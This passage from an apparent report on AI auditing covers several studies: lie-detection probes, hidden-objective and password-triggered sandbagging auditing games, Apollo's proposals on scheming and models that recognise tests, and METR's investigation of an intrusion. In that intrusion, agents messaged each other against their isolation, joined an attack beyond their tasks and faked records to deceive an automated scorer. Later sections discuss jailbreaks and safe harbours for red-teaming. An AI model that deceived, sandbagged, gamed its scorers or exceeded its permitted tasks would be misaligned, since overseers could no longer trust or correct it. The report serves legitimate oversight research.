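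With access only to the predicted labels, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is well short of reliable. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains traces of what the model actually processed. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

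A black-box auditor can measure a fairness gap accurately only if the answers come from the model and inputs in question. Cen and Alur had written that the results of black-box audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Cen also worked on the new experiment, in which an auditor who saw only labels could not detect the cheating at all. An auditor with a copy of the weights could avoid this problem by rerunning each query and comparing the answers, but only if the copy is the same model that customers use.

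The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong when instructed to deceive but right when instructed to answer truthfully. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

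Here, access to one hidden layer more than made up for having far fewer transcripts. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer worried about secrecy could therefore have given this auditor one layer and withheld the rest without weakening the audit much.

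However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under pressure lied by choosing a different answer from its usual one, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, about the same as guessing. More data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned peculiarities of the training examples. This is a serious problem for real audits, since an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for.

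The study covers only three tasks, and two of them used models far simpler than any commercial product. The researchers also had thousands of labelled lies to train on, which an auditor of a new model would not have. Their charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, which makes the auditor look more successful than a typical run would. On the other hand, better detection methods might achieve more with the same access. Unlike a human investigator, the probes also could not read company documents or choose their next question based on the last answer.

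The results therefore support Casper and colleagues on manipulation and lies, but not on simple fairness gaps, where an auditor would do better to ask for more queries. Goyal and colleagues found that one aspect of access can sometimes replace another, depending on the task, whereas Charnock and colleagues had argued that this generally isn't possible.

### Looking for behaviour that a model conceals

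In those experiments the auditor knew what to look for. In an *auditing game*, testers try to find a fault that researchers have hidden in a model. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, testers with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to the model's interface did not. This is direct evidence that access can decide the outcome of an audit. But it was a single game, and since the successful testers had both the weights and the data, it doesn't show that white-box access alone would have been enough.

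In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise on 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and most had learned not to admit it when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated them and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

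The tools that helped most did not require access to the model's internals. One used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and this raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but had little effect or reduced success on others. One white-box tool, which altered activations to push the model towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

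The agent often failed to use a tool, to separate useful evidence from noise, or to draw a conclusion from the evidence it had. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. Still, the results suggest that a tester with access to the weights won't necessarily find more. They also show that "black-box" can refer to different levels of access, since some methods given that label require switching off the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

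Testers have particular trouble detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two kinds apart using prompts, transcripts and probes of the models' activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

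The testers then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This is still valuable for a safety audit. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs to see its full ability, and may not care why it performed badly before. Fine-tuning access could reveal that ability even when nobody can prove the model was concealing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to, and that one team and ten models across all their games are too few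 to estimate a success rate.

Fine-tuning may also reveal hidden behaviour with less effort than a long search through prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the researchers did not know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other auditing methods, but it suggests that a developer could give testers useful fine-tuning access without handing over the weights.

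### Apollo Research's proposals for deeper access

Apollo Research, a company that tests leading models for deception before release, has made two proposals for deeper access. The first, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), addresses models that recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A tester can look for signs of this in the reasoning text, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, it found written signs of recognition at a rate of 0.8% and, using tools that read the activations, unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5%.

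Apollo Research asks for access to activations, raw reasoning text, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, outside evaluators should have access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This rule would be relatively easy to apply, because a regulator would only have to ask what the developer's staff had used, not decide which activations matter. But it would let a developer reduce its obligations by doing less testing of its own.

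Activation readings are not reliable either. In the sandbagging game, probes produced false alarms when models used double negatives. Apollo also has a commercial interest in deeper access, since it sells evaluations. But it is right that an outside tester who can't read activations has no way to check what the developer reports about them.

The second proposal concerns the period before a model is finished. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), the worry is *scheming*, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of this halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so that a test of the final version finds nothing. Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

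- *Checkpoint evaluations* test versions of the model saved at different stages of training. The evaluator doesn't need to see the training data.
- *Data inspections* examine what the model learned from, including example answers, practice tasks and the rewards it received. They could show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded deception.
- *Process reviews* examine the developer's decisions. If staff saw alarming reasoning text and responded by training on more pleasant text, they may have removed the warning sign and left the problem.

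Testers already have some limited access to earlier checkpoints. *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo Research compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier checkpoints when assessing them. Data inspections would expose far more of a company's secrets, and there is little evidence that they are necessary. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a model become a schemer outside an experiment. It argues that a plausible risk is enough to justify building the capacity now, because evaluators can't develop the methods without access and developers won't grant access until the methods exist.

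The main objection is that secrets could leak. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. Developers can protect bulk secrets by keeping the work on their own machines and limiting how much data leaves them, but an evaluator who learns a one-sentence secret can't forget it. For those secrets, Apollo relies mainly on confidentiality agreements and suggests starting with old training runs or data from a short stretch of training. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but testers would learn little from an old run about the model the company is about to release.

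Apollo points out that evaluators could work during training, so they need not delay a release. The demand on staff time would remain, and Charnock and colleagues consider it one of the two main obstacles to wider access, along with security. Engineers would have to prepare the data, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions during one of the busiest periods of a model's development. Apollo does not expect regulation to make such assessments compulsory in time, so for now its plan depends on developers agreeing to them.

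## Testing by invitation, under the developer's contract

Most deep testing by outsiders currently requires the developer's consent, as do the assessments that Apollo Research proposes. The developer picks the tester, and a contract between them sets what the tester may see and for how long, which questions it may pursue, and what it may publish.

Many of these contracts cover a short test before a model's release. METR (2026) describes one such test, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days, which is half the minimum Charnock and colleagues proposed. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on this information. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved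 the version that Anthropic published. METR discloses all these conditions, so readers can tell that its conclusions rest largely on Anthropic's own evidence.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires of signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but doesn't require anyone else to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test such a model, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

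A company may go without outside evaluators if its model is, roughly speaking, at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. A company that finds nobody qualified must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could be wide. Few organisations can test for the most serious risks, and evaluators qualify only if they have the expertise, can keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company first judges who meets those conditions, and it also writes the contract. If the only suitable evaluator refuses because the contract allows too little time, the company may be able to describe its search as unsuccessful. A signatory must explain to the AI Office why no outside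 evaluator took part, so the Office could challenge that claim, but the public may never see the explanation.

Signatories must also send the AI Office any reports by their outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A strict contract between a developer and a tester could therefore limit what the regulator routinely receives, as well as what the public can read.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Until the EU adopts technical standards, following the Code is one way for a company to show that it meets Article 55. A company that doesn't follow it must show compliance by other adequate means. A signatory that used no outside evaluators, without a valid exception, would not break the Act by that alone, but it would lose its simplest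 evidence of compliance, and the AI Office could ask what it had done instead. As a non-signatory, Meta can argue from the start that tests by its own staff are enough.

The Code is still more demanding than the laws in California and New York, which only require a developer to state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

### Three investigations by METR

The terms of an invitation vary widely, even for the same tester. METR published three large investigations in 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that four companies use internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examined the intrusion at Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules did not cover. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how much faster Anthropic now improves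 its models.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester | METR ran the exercise; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to take part | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access | Internal models with visible reasoning; non-public evidence on how companies control their agents | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board and nine researchers; no queries to the main model | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data such as computing use, and about fifteen interviews; no use of the unreleased models |
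| Time | 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site in July and August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Scope | Whether agents could deliberately cause harm inside the company | Seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Redaction | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the outline of the terms | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
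| Result | On hard tasks, agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively | About 700 agents joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own records | Models are improving at roughly twice the earlier rate |

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether agents at four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to act against the company running them. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, records that the companies had no editorial control over the public version beyond approving the evidence. METR stated that, apart from the gaps it had marked, none of the four had withheld anything important to its conclusions. Because the companies were rivals taking part in the same exercise, one that held back much more than the others would have risked standing out, a pressure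 that a developer negotiating alone with one tester doesn't face.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed terms for the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July 2026, and three researchers arrived that evening for a planned two days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

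The researchers wrote a report for OpenAI and raised questions about how it had assembled the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In a second report, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete. When they returned on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them a much larger set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple text search for the address of the message board that the agents had used to communicate. The researchers say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. The investigation would have been much weaker under an agreement that provided only the original two days of access.

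They also tested whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other testers could use the same method to check whether one of a developer's records accounts for another. OpenAI had supplied both records in this case, and the method can't reveal anything missing from both.

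About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents active at the time then joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked in small tests of a technique for deceiving an automated scorer.

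The agreed scope left out several things a reader would want to know. OpenAI had told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither period. Nor did it cover OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or how training had led to the behaviour. Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route. The question was reasonable,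 but its answer was the most likely of the seven to shift blame away from the model.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR had said that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. At OpenAI, the researchers got transcripts and interviews. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the unreleased model behind the other 95%. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

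The researchers also had more data than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), far too much for three people in six days. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack they were investigating. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but could not rule that out. A rival company's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process its secrets.

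OpenAI also limited what the researchers could publish. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They knew while drafting that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some "judgment calls", but stand by their conclusions.

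### What Anthropic told the public and what METR read

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

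Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not a plain falsehood, but it presented an uncertain figure close to two as if two were a firm upper limit. The omission matters under the stricter standard for a transparency duty, which is that a disclosure should be both true and complete. Nobody could have found the omission by testing the model, because it concerned the company's own estimate of its research speed. Readers of the public report could not have known that the private text was less certain.

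The estimate was also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

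The larger assessment came out on the same day. METR's staff had put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the performance of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks was probably rising at roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

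One part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise in the score since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

A result of 1 would mean no change. METR got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choices behind the calculation, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when the comparison included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

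The benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly threefold acceleration. METR also relied on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. He still welcomed the investigation, and suggested that Congress should demand the full report.

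According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because an explanation of why a laboratory's research has sped up could help a competitor do the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

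### Who controls the text

Letting a developer edit a report is different from letting it remove confidential facts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers who saw a striking estimate with little support could not have told whether METR had been careless or Anthropic had removed the rest of the support. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

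Redactions don't always matter this much. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed at OpenAI's request, including details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said that none of the removals had affected the conclusions or tone. He considered company review reasonable for a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A regulator relying on such a document as evidence of compliance would need to take that description seriously.

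### The terms for embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, the largest developers moved from inviting testers for particular projects to having them work inside their companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving these *embedded evaluators* ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

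The companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. One idea was to have staff observe the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

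Both ideas would reduce the risk of leaks but would weaken the evaluation. An engineer may speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two laboratories would make comparisons like the Frontier Risk Report harder, and there are few qualified people to share between companies. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's November assessment, published three weeks later, was an example of this overlap.

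Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), two days after the Reuters story. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive information. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, under terms that give them less access and narrower rights to publish. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

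OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because if a warning about a model appears a month after its release, customers will already have built products on it. METR now has agreements with both companies, so if either banned working at two laboratories, the ban could apply only to individuals.

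Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording seems broad enough to cover both a ten-day test with a summary that the developer could edit and a year of access to internal systems for six people.

### Is an invited tester a check on the developer?

Outside testers invited by developers have had deeper access than any statute discussed so far has given the public. Invited testing can also be fast, as when METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack ended. Developers benefit too, since they would presumably rather learn about vulnerabilities from a tester they invited. In two separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found several new vulnerabilities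 in each.

Invited testers can also disagree with their host in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, citing its sample size, question wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year, so criticism doesn't always end an invitation. But this is one company's record with one evaluator, and Anthropic had publicly committed to outside review.

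In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay starts with social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. The concern is serious because an evaluator may go easy on a friend without intending to. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but outsiders cannot tell how a more distant evaluator would have written the same reports.

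Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money. Gyges adds that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker in AI safety, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR spun out of, and a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on that one grant, though its access to the companies' models is harder to replace.

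METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that it could even record what the company does. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks and dealt with one question about one company. More money would help if METR could find people with the right skills whom the laboratories had not already hired.

Hiring more staff, however, would not give METR any authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and it could decline individual requests during the assessment. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore misleading about who holds the power, though Gyges goes too far in calling it a "malicious lie", since the essay offers no evidence of Amodei's intentions. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, within the limits of its contract, but it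 relies on others to act on it. Auditors required by statute would at least be harder to dismiss.

An invitation system also produces evidence only about companies that issue invitations. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to November 2026 includes ten reviews and tests of named developers, seven of Anthropic and three of OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report. METR's most detailed criticism is of Anthropic, which has been among the companies most willing to let it in, so a reader comparing public records could think better of a developer that has worse problems but invites nobody.

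## Testing without the developer's permission

In *uninvited testing*, also called adversarial testing, academics, journalists or hobbyists get an account and probe a released product with no agreement beyond the terms every customer accepts. They see what ordinary users see, and the developer has no contractual right to choose their questions or edit their findings. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found this way. Some testers got around chatbots' safety rules by writing in languages with little training data, and others removed a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

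Testing without permission works best on products that anyone can buy, such as a chatbot. The CV-ranking tool is sold only to employers, so a researcher would need to borrow an employer's login or submit many job applications. Researchers who test without permission also rarely get more than black-box access, which limits what they can find.

### What an uninvited tester risks

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others, and found that the terms prohibited much independent testing. For example, a rule against generating hate speech is meant for people who want hate speech, but it also applies to a researcher checking whether a chatbot will produce it.

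The usual penalty for testing without permission is an account ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how typical they were. They do describe the case of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduces copyrighted work. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and updated its terms, in which it warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. For an academic who uses the same account for other work, the harm from a ban could outweigh the value of the study.

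A tester who breaks the terms might also be sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind, but when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

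In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher. It also defines such research as work on security flaws, which may not include a study of whether a hiring tool gives older applicants lower scores.

Cost is another obstacle. To find out which parts of a CV led the tool to reject it, a researcher could use SHAP or LIME, two common methods that make many slight changes to the input and measure how the output changes. According to Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, SHAP by default needs 500 extra queries to explain one decision and LIME needs 5,000. Explaining 1,000 rejections would therefore take between 500,000 and 5 million queries, which the researcher would have to pay for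 and fit within the developer's usage limits.

Rawal and colleagues offer a method that needs no further queries to the tool. It fits a simple model to decisions the tester has already collected and learns how well each feature predicts the outcome when others are hidden. It can also include facts that the tool never received, such as the applicant's age. In a test on court judgments, its choice of important passages matched human annotators' about as well as SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect). However, it measures only what predicts a rejection. To find out whether the same applicant would have got an interview with a later graduation date, someone still has to submit the altered CV.

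The product may also change during the study. Academics told the US Copyright Office in 2024 that companies alter or withdraw models while researchers are testing them, without documenting the changes, and sometimes don't disclose which model a product uses. They had also seen companies cut off access to output probabilities. If a researcher reports a fault in March and nobody can reproduce it in May, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed it or the researcher was wrong unless the old version is still available.

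### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises. In a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the researchers announced an open letter calling for such protections.

The first promise is a *legal safe harbour*. The developer agrees not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the research. Some companies already had safe harbours for traditional security work, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers whose findings criticised a company depended on that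 company's judgement. The proposal would take that decision out of the company's sole control.

The second is a *technical safe harbour*, which protects the researcher's account. A company that has promised not to sue can still close an account, and automated systems may do so without anyone considering the purpose of the queries. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to prevent this:

- *Review beforehand.* Universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them access through their own keys to the developer's system. The organisation is responsible for any misuse under its keys.
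- *Review afterwards.* The developer explains suspensions, hears appeals, ideally with independent reviewers, and restores accounts that it closed wrongly.

Researchers would also have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The delay gives the developer time to fix a flaw but no power to stop publication. It also means the public may keep using a faulty product for three months before learning about the fault.

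A company can waive its own legal claims against a tester, but it can't protect the tester from prosecution. This matters for image generators because producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even when the purpose is to show that a model will make them. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to consider protections for that kind of testing.

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers thought it was still unclear which activities this covered.

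### Would misusers hide behind it?

One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would send many of the same prompts as someone testing whether the chatbot gives such help.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, judged afterwards, not on what they call themselves. To claim it, testers must be able to show that they reported what they found, harmed nobody and kept within the rules. The bug-bounty company HackerOne uses a similar test, under which research done for extortion, for example, is not in good faith. A thief who used a chatbot's instructions to break into a bank could show a court none of this, so the legal promise would not protect him.

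This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. If a developer doesn't suspend a suspicious user because he might be a researcher, and he then obtains instructions for making a pathogen, he will still have them after a later finding of bad faith. Review beforehand seems necessary for the most dangerous subjects. For most others, such as bias, plagiarism or false medical advice, one more test does little harm, and an appeal after a mistaken suspension is probably enough. The developer can leave its filters on in either case, since the proposal protects testers from punishment but doesn't entitle them to an answer.

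### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. Supporters, including HackerOne and several of the academics behind the safe-harbour proposal, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. A section of the Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research. Trade groups for app makers, disc copy-protection and the creative industries opposed the exemption.

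The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing it. Her reasons, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more favourable to researchers than the outcome suggests. She thought their use of the systems was probably lawful under copyright, and that section 1201 probably didn't forbid what they were doing in the first place. She considered three barriers:

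| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why this is probably not illegal circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a ban | The researcher logs in with valid details, even if the terms forbid it |
| Rate limits | Spacing out queries or changing internet address | The limit tells users to wait; it doesn't ask for a key |
| Safety training and filters | Writing a "jailbreak" prompt, such as a role-play that disguises the request | The system processes the prompt like any other |

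The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed on the first two. It partly disagreed on the third, because it thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden standing instructions would be circumvention. It supported an exemption.

The Register also found that the companies' control of their own platforms was holding researchers back, not section 1201 as they had argued, and that an exemption could not change this. As evidence, she quoted the safe-harbour paper's concession that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. She noted that nobody had named a study abandoned because of section 1201, and that researchers had published jailbreak tests of ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without apparent trouble.

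That last point is weaker than it looks because published studies don't show how many others were never started. Longpre and colleagues admit that their evidence has the same gap, since they spoke mainly to people who had gone ahead with their research. But the best-documented case supports the Register. One team had to limit its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension, and the team did not mention copyright law as a reason.

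The Librarian of Congress accepted the recommendation in full. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news" because researchers can now cite an official view that common techniques don't violate section 1201. A court could still disagree, and the Office took no position on contracts or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

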